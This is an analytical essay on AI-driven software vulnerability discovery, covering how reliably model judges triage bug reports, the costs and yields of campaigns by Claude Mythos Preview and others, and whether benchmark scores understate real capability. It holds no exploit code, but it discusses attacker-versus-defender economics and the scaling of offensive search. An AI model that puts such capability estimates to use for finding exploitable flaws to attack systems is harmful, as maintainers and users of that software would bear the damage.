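Some studies report that models judge vulnerability reports almost as well as people do. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), the judge was wrong 1.5 percent of the time when it said a report matched the real flaw and 9.0 percent of the time when it said a report did not. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a model judging inputs meant to trigger memory-safety bugs was right 99.1 percent of the time when it accepted an input, and it accepted 97.2 percent of the valid inputs.

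The first two judges could compare the report with a known answer, and the third dealt with bugs that cause a crash. A model checking an unknown flaw may have only the report and the code. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report may bias such a judge, and its system tries to run the suspected attack instead.

Even an imperfect judge can save a lot of reading. Suppose one report in 50 is true, and a judge accepts 90 percent of true reports and rejects 90 percent of false ones. It would pass on about six of the 50, cutting the reading time per bug from 25 hours to about three, but it would miss a tenth of the bugs. A judge that accepts most false reports would help much less. Agarwal cites a study in which model judges accepted 96 percent of correct items but rejected fewer than 25 percent of incorrect ones. At those rates, each bug would still take almost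 20 hours of reading.

A single agreement rate can hide how many real vulnerabilities a triage system rejects. If only 5 percent of incoming reports were real, a system that rejected everything would agree with engineers 95 percent of the time. Elastic, a software company, says that its triage agents agree with its engineers on 85 percent of 764 reports with known outcomes, at about $2 a report. It does not say how many real vulnerabilities the agents would have rejected. It also tuned the agents' rules on a larger collection of reports that may include the 764.

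In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, each model reviewed its own findings in a separate session. Later review judged 680 of 1,232 rejected reports to be true. Many of these duplicated findings that the same model had kept, so the models seem to have lost only about 455 distinct flaws, roughly one in ten, and kept 3,979. These totals include ordinary bugs and count a flaw once for each scan that reported it.

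Contrast Security got much less from the same idea. Claude reviewed 523 of its own findings, confirmed 1.1 percent and left 73 percent undecided. A panel of three models from different developers confirmed 14.9 percent and left 57 percent undecided, so people still had to check about 300 reports. Engineers then found that half of the "remaining findings" were false. SC Media applies this figure to the undecided findings, but Contrast's post later applies it to those that passed the panel. If the post is right, a confirmed finding had only a 50 percent chance of being real.

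Adding more reviewers does not necessarily fix these errors. Agarwal describes a search of the OpenSSL encryption library in which more than 80 agents, ten of them dedicated reviewers, endorsed a flaw that did not exist. They believed an attacker could learn about an encrypted message by watching how the library responded to altered copies of it. A fresh model instance compiled the library, ran three test cases, and found identical responses where the flaw would have produced different ones. All the agents had made the same mistaken assumption about what happens after one of the library's checks.

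If ten reviewers each had an independent 10 percent chance of error, all ten would be wrong once in ten billion cases, so these reviewers' mistakes were evidently not independent. Agents also unanimously rejected a real overflow in lcms2, an image-color library, because the only known way to trigger it needed a 174-megabyte file. Another agent later found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger, and the flaw received a CVE number. Agarwal ran these searches alone and did not test the parts of the review system separately, so the results are better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they happen.

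Having a different developer's model check vulnerability reports may help, but the evidence is thin. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. A strong outside model did not find significantly more of them than the original model did in a fresh session. One review by each model found a combined 56.7 percent of the errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two reviews by the original model. Two reviews by the outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from the outside model's ability rather than its independence. Song also tested error-finding, which is a different task from judging an existing vulnerability report.

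### Flaws that do not cause a crash

The Firefox result supports the claim that a crash detector removes false memory bugs. Supporters of AI scanning can argue that a second model then removes most other mistakes, so people see only what is left. That is harder to defend for flaws that leave the program running normally.

*The History Is the Detector* includes path traversal and command injection among its examples. In command injection, a program passes an attacker's text to the operating system as a command. In both cases the program does what its code says, so a test needs a rule about what should not happen. For path traversal, a tester can place a secret file outside the permitted folder and check whether an attack can read it.

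Authorization flaws are harder to confirm because the developers may never have written the rule down. If a manager can open an employee's file, an automated check cannot determine whether that is a leak or intended. Contrast Security's two clearest true findings were both authorization flaws. One let users bypass a permission check, and the other allowed access to individual records without checking who owned them. Two of its three scanners found both flaws, while the cheapest found neither. Models can therefore help find the flaws that are hardest to prove automatically.

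*The History Is the Detector* reports that a system built to produce runtime evidence obtained it for only 644 of its 2,933 findings (22 percent) across 14 projects. The other findings are not necessarily false, since the system could not set up a working test for some of them, but a user would still have to read or dismiss them.

The web gateway in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* is the best test of whether model review can filter out false reports without a crash detector. Most of its confirmed flaws involved bypassed policies, misdirected network requests, exposed secrets or access control. After each model filtered its own findings, 5.5 to 34.5 percent of the remaining security reports were false or unresolved, with a median of about 16 percent. That is far better than one true report in 50, and it supports the claim that model review can remove much of the noise.

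However, the study used a model from a different developer and tests in a sealed environment to decide which of those reports were true. No outside expert reviewed all of them, and the study cautions that the gateway's maintainers might regard some confirmed flaws as acceptable risks. Contrast Security had human engineers check its reports and found many more false ones. Its applications had also undergone years of scanning and annual security tests, so they probably contained fewer easy flaws. The same scanner would have lower precision on such code even if it made no more mistakes per line.

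Better elicitation can also increase the number of reports to review. On the gateway, a detailed security prompt raised GLM-5.1's average from 30.5 confirmed security flaws per run to 71.5. The share of false or unresolved reports rose from 13 to 28 percent, so their number grew about sixfold, from roughly 5 per run to 28. The extra flaws were probably worth the added review, but a score that counts only true finds would not reflect that work.

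Reviewers who know the system can also correct exaggerated severity, another common error. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* covers a scan of 281 open-source projects that produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. External security firms reviewed 1,900 and judged 90.8 percent of them real. Those 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so the rate may not hold for the other 21,119.

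Mythos Preview overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 findings from that scan that received CVE numbers, and understated one. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for coordinating automated tasks, as critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, accepted only one of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from a Mythos scan and rated it low severity.

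The need to check reports limits what a large budget can achieve. For memory-safety bugs, a user with a crash detector can reduce the output of a thousand runs to a short list of demonstrated faults, so pass@1,000 is a reasonable guide to what that user will notice. For authorization flaws, a user with unlimited tokens but two reviewers may be able to use only a handful of runs.

### Attackers and defenders

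David Lindner, Contrast Security's head of information security, told SC Media that false positives matter less to attackers "as long as they find enough true positives to work with." If 2 percent of the company's 3,560 findings were real, there would be about 71 real flaws. At half an hour per report, a defender who had to read every report would need 1,780 hours, while an attacker who stopped at the first real flaw would need about 25.

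The attacker's advantage shrinks if most real flaws are useless for an attack. If only seven of the 71 were useful, finding one would take about 220 hours on average, and the attacker would still have to write a working exploit. But an attacker who needs only one way in can skip reports that are hard to check, such as uncertain ones about permissions, and look only for memory bugs that cause crashes. A defender who did the same would leave the permission flaws unfixed.

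Defenders have the advantage of knowing which users should have access to what, and they can repair suspicious code without proving that anyone could exploit it. In an article quoted by LWN, Mozilla argues that cheap discovery helps defenders in the long run, because attackers have profited from bugs that only months of expensive human work could find. Tech Trenches' *AI Finds the Holes*, an opinion piece by a software engineer, counters that attackers can use the same tools, while defenders have to confirm and repair flaws faster than new code arrives.

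Mozilla's argument depends on having enough people to review and fix what the models find. In the scan of 281 projects, maintainers had received 1,596 reports by May 22, 2026, and 97 fixes had reached the projects' code. That count came early, and repairs take time. But if each review took half an hour, the 21,119 candidates that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed would take one full-time expert about five years.

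## What field campaigns ran, spent and found

Anthropic's scan of open-source projects produced more candidate vulnerabilities than reviewers could handle, but the company hasn't said how many runs it made or what they cost. Only four of the eleven published campaigns in the table have figures for both effort and cost.

| Target | Model | Runs | Scaffold | Spending | Confirmed finds | Who confirmed them |
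|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Claude Mythos Preview | About 1,000 | Coding agent, one file per run, then a checking agent | Under $20,000 | One 27-year-old flaw; several dozen other findings | OpenBSD's developers fixed the old flaw; not disclosed for the rest |
| FFmpeg | Claude Mythos Preview | Several hundred | Same | About $10,000 | At least three | FFmpeg's developers |
| Linux kernel | Claude Mythos Preview | Several thousand | Same | Not disclosed | Total not disclosed | Kernel developers fixed some |
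| Open-source libraries | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not disclosed | Standard tools in a virtual machine | Not disclosed | Over 500 | Validated, according to Anthropic |
| Firefox | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not disclosed; nearly 6,000 files | Agent with automatic crash checks | Not disclosed | 22 | Mozilla |
| Over 1,000 open-source projects | Claude Mythos Preview | Not disclosed | Agents that map, scan and triage | Not disclosed | 1,587 of 1,752 assessed | Six security firms and Anthropic |
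| Glasswing partners' own software | Claude Mythos Preview | Not disclosed | Similar tools, varying by partner | Not disclosed | Over 10,000 | The partners |
| AI Cyber Challenge final | Various | Seven systems, about 143 hours; 1.9 million model queries | Each team's own | $359,000 | 54 of 63 planted flaws; 18 real ones | Competition organizers |
| WordPress plugins | Not disclosed | 95 tasks | Code analysis, then automatic tests in a browser | About $20 per find | Over 300 | The researchers who ran it |
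| curl, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | One scan; runs not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | One | curl's maintainers |
| curl, November 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | Not disclosed | Five | curl's maintainers |

Companies rarely publish searches that found nothing, so the table can't show an average yield. The counts also depend on who judged the findings. Mozilla and the curl maintainers decided what counted as a vulnerability in their own software, while the WordPress researchers checked their own findings.

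### How Anthropic searched with Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues used the same simple scaffold for all the bugs they describe. It starts Claude Code with a one-paragraph prompt to look for a vulnerability in the program.

Before the search, the model rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles logins or reads data from the internet may get a 5. The scaffold then assigns each agent a different file to focus on, starting with the highest ratings. Another agent then judges whether each reported bug is real and important, which filters out real but trivial bugs, such as one that would affect one user in a million. Anthropic triages the remaining reports and sends the most severe bugs to professional reviewers before it tells the maintainers.

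Several benchmarks already use Claude Code as a stock scaffold, so the agent gave Anthropic little advantage over a benchmark run. The campaign mainly added many more runs, a way to spread them across the code, and a filter for the results.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is in the code that tracks which network packets have arrived. It lets a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, a basic internet protocol. Carlini and colleagues call it the most critical vulnerability they found in OpenBSD.

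The run that found the bug cost under $50, but the cost of finding it has to include the whole thousand-run campaign, which came to under $20,000. If each file got one run, and a run on the faulty file had a 50% chance of finding the bug, half of such campaigns would miss it and finding it would cost about $40,000 on average. If that run always succeeded, the cost would still be close to $20,000.

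That cost also covers the several dozen other findings. If there were about 50, each cost up to $400, excluding the time people spent checking it. That figure matters to a user who would be happy with any of the bugs. A user who needs one as serious as the TCP flaw should expect to pay for something like the whole campaign. The $50 figure is relevant only to someone who already knows where to look.

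FFmpeg is a library that handles video for nearly every major service. Several hundred runs on it cost about $10,000, probably $15 to $35 each. They found a 16-year-old flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed, although Anthropic does not rate it critical and thinks it would be hard to exploit. FFmpeg's developers fixed three of the reported flaws in version 8.1, and Anthropic was still disclosing many others. The runs cost over $3,000 for each of the three fixed flaws, but that figure will fall as the developers accept more reports.

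Several hours of scanning hundreds of FreeBSD files found a 17-year-old flaw and produced a working exploit that gives an outsider full control of a file server. Anthropic does not give the cost of that search.

Results on the Linux kernel were more mixed. Mythos Preview found a number of flaws, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans produced no working remote attack because the kernel has several layers of defense. The model did produce nearly a dozen exploits that give full control to someone who can already run programs on the machine. This is a rare published case of a large search that missed one of its goals. At the average price of the OpenBSD scans, three thousand scans would cost up to $60,000.

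Outsiders could check little of this when the report came out in April 2026. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities, and Anthropic withheld the details of most of the others. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports and exploits. Anthropic can use these later to prove that it already had the documents, but outsiders can't use them in the meantime to check whether the flaws are real or serious.

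### One run on each of 7,000 entry points

The same report includes a test that works much more like a benchmark. Anthropic regularly runs its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. It grades the worst crash from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program executes.

| Worst crash in a single run | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
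|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 or 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tier 3 or 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a low-tier crash at 8.5 percent of the entry points and took full control at about one in 700. Its ten full-control hijacks were on separate, fully patched targets. If the two models were equally likely to achieve a hijack, the chance of a ten-to-zero split in either direction would be only about 1 in 500.

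The two models can be compared because each had one run on the same entry points. Anthropic has not published an OpenBSD campaign with an older model and the same budget, so the thousand runs cannot show how much of the result came from the model. They do show what a large search can find in one heavily audited system, which a single pass over a thousand projects cannot show. More runs on the 7,000 entry points could raise the count of ten hijacks but not lower it.

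The grading also affects what each search reveals. The OpenBSD flaw crashes the machine without giving the attacker control, so it would probably score near the bottom of the five tiers. A reader who checked only the top tier would miss a bug that could take down servers across a network.

Results in the top tiers can be misleading. Opus 4.6's single runs produced only one crash above tier 2, yet in February 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source libraries. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that it needed little or no prompting. SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model searched for memory bugs in a virtual machine, with ordinary utilities and fuzzers but no custom scaffold.

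Extra runs may explain only part of that difference. Anthropic has not disclosed how many runs the campaign took, and the two counts measure different things. The tiers grade how far the model pushed a crash toward control of the program, while a severity rating estimates what an attacker could do with the flaw. Reviewers might have rated many of the flaws behind the model's 250 or more low-tier crashes as high severity, so the gap in finding serious bugs could be much smaller than one against 500.

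### Firefox and Project Glasswing

Ben Asher and colleagues chose Firefox because they needed a harder test than CyberGym, where Claude Opus 4.5 had come close to solving every task by late 2025. They first had Opus 4.6 look for known flaws in earlier versions of Firefox. It found a high percentage of them, but some may have been in its training data, so they moved on to the current version.

The model found its 22 vulnerabilities there in two weeks, about one for every 270 files it scanned. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

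Anthropic does not give the cost of this search but says that finding the vulnerabilities was ten times cheaper than exploiting them. The exploit test cost about $4,000 and succeeded twice, or about $2,000 per exploit. A tenth of that is $200 per vulnerability, which would put the whole search at about $4,400, or less than a dollar per file. That seems low compared with an average of up to $20 a run on OpenBSD, even allowing for the different model, so the ratio is probably only a loose estimate.

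Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. The increase is impressive because the earlier search had already removed some bugs. But Anthropic does not compare the effort behind the two searches, and Mozilla may have done far more runs with Mythos Preview.

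Mozilla's result is part of Project Glasswing, which gives about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software. In the first month, they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considers the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

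Unlike outside users, these partners know their own code and can decide quickly whether a report matters. They also chose to join a program run by the model's developer, which published the totals. The totals are good evidence that the model finds many real bugs in important software, but nobody can calculate a yield from them without the number of runs or the cost.

Anthropic gives more detail on its own open-source scan, but not on what it spent. It says the scan covered more than 1,000 projects, while Help Net Security gives 281, and neither explains the difference. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates as high or critical severity. By late May 2026, six outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were valid and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical.

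The reviewers therefore lowered the severity of about 31 percent of the valid findings. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89 percent of 198 reports. The April sample was small and may have covered all severity levels, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the later result is a better guide to how many of the model's highest severity ratings reviewers will confirm.

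From the same review, Anthropic estimates that the scan has already found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws. That is 62.4 percent of the 6,202 candidates, on the assumption that unreviewed candidates prove to be flaws of that severity as often as reviewed ones.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge publishes what its searches cost and, because the organizers planted most of the flaws, what they missed. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for model queries over about 143 hours.

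The systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent, and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 percent. Some accounts give 77 percent for the final because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected this to 63.

The 86 percent is a combined score for seven different systems, so it does not show how many flaws any one of them found. The organizers also gave the systems a good deal of help, which made the task easier than searching a whole project with no hints. Thirty of the 63 flaws were in challenges limited to a recent change to the code, and the changes that contained planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long. Every scored project came with at least one working entry point for test inputs. Some challenges included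 alerts from a code scanner, eight of which were correct.

The organizers wrote most of the flaws for the competition, so the models could not have memorized those. The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, 12 in Java projects and six in C projects. Maintainers had independently discovered and fixed one of the six in C. DARPA says the systems analyzed 54 million lines of code, which works out to one unplanted vulnerability for every three million lines.

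These results came only partly from language models. Zhang and colleagues found that all seven teams ran conventional fuzzers in parallel, and two relied on fuzzing alone to trigger flaws, with models in a supporting role. The winner, Team Atlanta, combined several independent methods on the principle that any technique that found something new was worth including. Trail of Bits came second while avoiding the most expensive reasoning models.

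DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on 1.9 million model queries. Most of the rest paid for ordinary computing. The teams spent only 38 percent of the $945,000 available, so a lack of money probably wasn't the main reason they missed nine planted flaws. The scoring may have discouraged longer searches, since late submissions lost up to half their points and wrong answers reduced a team's score.

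Teams still had to control their costs. *OSS-CRS* (2026), a project to make the competition's systems usable elsewhere, warns that a system without budget controls can cost more than $1,000 an hour. At that rate, 143 hours would cost more than a team's $135,000 allowance.

DARPA's best-known cost figure, about $152, is per task rather than per bug. DARPA counts any successful submission as a task, including a patch or a correct verdict on a scanner's alert, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Dividing the total cost by the 72 different flaws gives about $5,000 each, but that total also covers the patches and seven teams' overlapping work. A single team looking only for bugs could have spent less on each one.

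### Prices from $20 to thousands of dollars

Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes a system for finding vulnerabilities in WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for websites. Researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security built it in three days. The system analyzed the plugins' code, installed each plugin in an isolated environment, and tested suspected flaws through a browser. In 72 hours of scanning, it found more than 300 critical zero-days at an average of about $20 each.

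Steven Yu, one of the researchers, warns that the price of finding flaws depends heavily on the code. WordPress has more than a million plugins, many maintained by unpaid volunteers with no security budget. A user who spent $6,000, roughly this campaign's total, on OpenBSD or Firefox could not expect to find 300 critical flaws.

It is also unclear what the $20 includes. The system's dashboard recorded about 222 million tokens. If those tokens accounted for the whole $6,000, they cost roughly $27 per million, while AISI paid less than $1 per million when it ran Claude Opus models on its simulated company network. The researchers may have used a more expensive model, used more output tokens, or included other costs.

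The researchers verified every find by hand, which took 30 to 60 minutes per vulnerability. At the $72 an hour that Contrast Security assumed for its own reviewers, checking would have cost $36 to $72 per vulnerability, more than finding it, for a total of $56 to $92 per confirmed find. Checking would have taken much longer if the browser tests had not already removed more than 80 percent of the false positives.

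The system's automatic tests also couldn't confirm flaws that could be tested only with a working payment account or a code sent by text message. More runs wouldn't help in these cases, although a person could supply the missing account.

The security company depthfirst reported finding 21 bugs in FFmpeg for about $1,000, or $48 each. Its efficiency can't be compared with that of Anthropic's $10,000 search of FFmpeg, because Anthropic has not said how many bugs that search found.

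Help Net Security estimates that finding a vulnerability worth acting on costs a few thousand dollars, with no guarantee of high severity. That estimate and the $20 could both be right, because a volunteer's plugin may never have had a security review, whereas years of fuzzing have already removed the easier bugs from FFmpeg and OpenBSD. The cost per flaw also rises when a user counts only serious flaws, or only those that the maintainers accept.

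### Two scans of curl

The curl project shows how little a scan can find in well-tested code. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), by the project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the Mythos scan of about 178,000 lines of code. Someone with access to the model ran the scan for him and sent him the report on May 6, 2026. Of the five vulnerabilities reported, the maintainers accepted one, which was low-severity.

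The curl team needed several hours to check the five claimed vulnerabilities. Of the four it rejected, three were limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and the other was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not label as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false positives.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had. Over the previous eight to ten months, scanners from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, probably a dozen or more of them for published vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had an easier job because they scanned curl first.

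Later disclosures suggest that the Mythos scan missed many vulnerabilities. curl had published 188 vulnerabilities when Stenberg wrote about the scan. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the total number of security fixes had reached 215 with version 8.22.0, and that another 22 were due on October 14. One of the 22 was of high severity, the third such flaw in curl since 2021. That makes about 49 vulnerabilities in five months, of which the scan had reported one. Some may have entered the code after the scan, and Stenberg does not say how people found the 22.

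Nobody has said how many runs the May scan involved or what it cost, and it may have been far smaller than the thousand-run search of OpenBSD. Its result is therefore weak evidence that little was left to find, and equally weak evidence of the limits of Mythos Preview's ability. Stenberg's narrower point still holds, since nothing in this report showed the model outperforming the earlier tools.

In the autumn, curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects. The first delivery, on November 5, contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backward, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

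On these figures, 91 percent of the reports described a real problem but only 11 percent described a vulnerability. Part of the gap arose because curl had begun to reject unlikely problems that it might once have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities. The outside firms that reviewed Anthropic's larger scan may have been more lenient than curl's maintainers, in which case some of the 1,587 "valid" findings would also end up as ordinary bugs.

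curl confirmed 81 vulnerabilities from all sources in 2026 up to that point, so the service supplied about 6 percent of them. Stenberg welcomed the bug fixes but found the reports too long and the flaws mostly theoretical. He says the project may reconsider taking part if later deliveries are equally trivial.

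## Whether standard scores understate what a well-resourced user can extract

Field results as uneven as those from curl and Firefox cannot settle whether benchmark scores are too low in general. The case that they are depends on five premises:

1. Standard scores come from a few capped runs with a plain scaffold.
2. Relaxing each of these limits raises success on the same tasks.
3. The gain carries over to unknown bugs in real code.
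4. Users can pick out the true finds at a bearable cost.
5. The users in question can pay for such a campaign and build it.

If all five hold, a standard score understates what a well-resourced user can extract from the model. A well-resourced user here is someone who has both the money to pay for many long runs and the skill to build a scaffold and check its output.

Standard scores could understate a well-resourced user's results in three ways. A score may be lower than the user's chance of finding a given bug, or lower than the chance of finding any usable bug in a target, which may be all an attacker needs. Two models' scores may also be closer together than the results a user could get from them. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others. For example, a model that misses nine bugs in ten may still find at least one in almost every large program.

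### Few runs, short runs and plain scaffolds

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the main budgets of ten earlier security benchmarks. Six cap time at between half an hour and six hours, and four cap steps or tool calls at between 75 and 300. Most of the benchmarks described earlier also use a stock scaffold and one run per task, so the first premise is true of the usual protocol.

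Not every published score understates what a well-resourced user can extract. AISI lets its simulated network attacks run to 100 million tokens, and Anthropic has published results with 30 trials per task. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitGym score as 25 with two hours per task and 35 with six, presumably in percent. Someone who mistook the 35 for a two-hour score and added an allowance for longer runs would count the same gain twice.

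The same review puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6 on CyberGym, so even unlimited spending could add only about 16 points. According to Kim and colleagues, Anthropic has dropped CyberGym from its system card because models were scoring close to the maximum. If extra spending raises a model's score only slightly on a benchmark this easy, that is no evidence that it would help little on harder targets.

### Ten runs at two budgets

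AISI illustrates the effect of the run budget with hypothetical success rates of 5 percent at 2 million tokens and 30 percent at 50 million. If every task is equally hard, ten runs would raise the chance of at least one success to 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10) at the smaller budget and 97 percent (1 − 0.7^10) at the larger one.

Those are upper limits, because real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that at 2 million tokens the model has a 50 percent chance on 5 percent of the tasks, a 10 percent chance on another 25 percent, and no chance on the rest. Suppose also that at 50 million tokens it has a 90 percent chance on 20 percent of the tasks, a 30 percent chance on another 40 percent, and no chance on the rest. The averages for one run are still 5 and 30 percent.

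| Runs per task and cap | All tasks equally hard | Mixed difficulty | Each task always or never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, 2 million tokens | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Ten runs, 2 million tokens | 40% | 21% | 5% |
| 25 runs, 2 million tokens | 72% | 28% | 5% |
| One run, 50 million tokens | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Ten runs, 50 million tokens | 97% | 59% | 30% |

Twenty-five short runs use at most as many tokens as one long run. They solve more than twice as many tasks as the long run if all tasks are equally hard, but slightly fewer if difficulty varies. A user cannot tell from a published average which result to expect. In both cases, a user who makes ten long runs solves far more than the 5 percent reported for the short test, at a cost of about $100 per task if each run costs what AISI's did on average.

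Capability curves flatten, but this does not refute the second premise, because a flat curve shows only that one kind of spending has stopped helping. The user can still try more runs or another scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain less than older ones when a user splits a fixed budget into many fresh starts. This is largely because newer models make better use of one long run. AISI found that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

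Extra runs and tokens may not help, but they cannot undo a success that a crash detector has already recorded. A different scaffold, however, can make results worse, as coaching apparently did for Gemini 3.1 Pro on ExploitBench. The premise therefore holds for scaffolds only if the user tries several and keeps the best, which takes money and skill.

AISI concludes that fixed budgets "can systematically underestimate" what the best agents can do, especially newer ones. The results support this for tasks with a known solution. AISI did not test whether the same models would find more unknown bugs, but its claim does not depend on the answer.

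### Unknown bugs in the Windows kernel

CyberGym gives the agent a known bug. Wang and colleagues took all the bugs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, so a fuzzer had already found each one. A user who searches the same projects today is looking for bugs the fuzzers missed, and extra runs could raise a CyberGym score without finding any of those.

Kim and colleagues test most directly whether the gains carry over. They gave seven models twelve components of a December 2025 version of the Windows kernel. The agents had a debugger and a disassembler, which turns a compiled program back into readable instructions, but no source code and no hint of where a bug might be. They had to support each report with a program that crashed the machine. Each model made one run per component, which lasted about a day and was capped at 3 million output tokens. This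 cap is much more generous than AISI's caps, which also count input tokens.

| Model | Bugs found in the first 2 million tokens per run | Bugs found in the third million | Targets with at least one bug, of 12 | Share of reports that described a new, real bug | Model cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 73 | 43 | 12 | 84% | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 14 | 9 | 86% | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24 | 1 | 6 | 60% | $165 |
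| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 2 | 6 | 79% | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 47% | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 50% | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | 4 | 57% | $23 |

Longer runs helped some models more than others. GPT-6 Sol found 51 bugs in the first million tokens of each run, 22 in the second and 43 in the third, while Grok 4.7 found 18, 6 and 1. Tripling the budget multiplied Sol's yield by 2.3 and Grok's by only 1.4. In the ExploitGym scores above, tripling the time multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's result by 1.4, so a benchmark gain is at best a rough guide to the gain in the field. A large driver can also keep yielding bugs after a benchmark would have run out of tasks.

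Repetition also helped in a second experiment, in which Kim and colleagues used Sol to make 11 passes over all twelve targets, with different disassemblers and a cap of 2 million output tokens per run. On average, one pass found 29 bugs that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. The 11 passes together found 125, about four times as many. Changing disassemblers between passes may account for some of that increase.

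The same experiment suggests that a short test can miss the value of a better tool. After a million tokens, Sol had found an average of 46 bugs with either disassembler, Ghidra or IDA Pro. After 2 million, it had found 70 with Ghidra and 85 with IDA Pro. That difference could be chance, because two of the twelve targets account for most of it. Removing the disassembler had a much clearer effect, reducing the number of bugs found by 67 percent.

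These results support the third premise for Sol, but they come from a favorable target. The version of Windows was nine months old, and Microsoft had since fixed at least 228 vulnerabilities in it. Only 46 of Sol's 116 bugs still crashed the newer version. Three components that read disk images, out of twelve components in total, contained 99 of the 116 bugs. Each model also made only one run per target, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

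The study could also be biased, because OpenAI supported it with a grant and the OpenAI model that found the most bugs also judged the reports. However, Claude Opus 5 gave almost identical verdicts in tests with known answers, and human reviewers corrected the final results.

Few studies let us compare models' benchmark scores with what the same models find in real software. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the highest reported score of the seven models on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, but it came fourth in the Windows search. Its twelve runs cost $208 in total, though, so a user could have repeated them about twenty times for the price of Sol's runs. Nobody has tested whether twenty repetitions would find as much as Sol did.

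Scores on security benchmarks may mislead in the same way. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which GLM 5.3 wrote complete browser-engine exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos Preview. Yet GLM 5.3 found only 13 bugs in Windows, about a ninth of Sol's total. Mythos Preview was not in the Windows test, so these results cannot show whether the exploit benchmark would have predicted how the models ranked in the field. A proper comparison would need scores for all seven models on one security benchmark.

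### Finds that leave nothing to replay

In the Windows test, sorting true reports from false ones was mostly mechanical. Software replayed each crash on fresh machines, and a model then compared the evidence with the agent's explanation. Of the 58 reports that Kim and colleagues rejected, 12 lacked a required file, 21 did not build and 24 produced no verified crash. Human reviewers overturned one of the 277 accepted reports they checked. The fourth premise clearly holds for bugs of this kind.

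No check comparable to replay exists for authorization flaws, so a person has to judge each report. This is a serious objection, because a large campaign could produce more reports than its owner can read.

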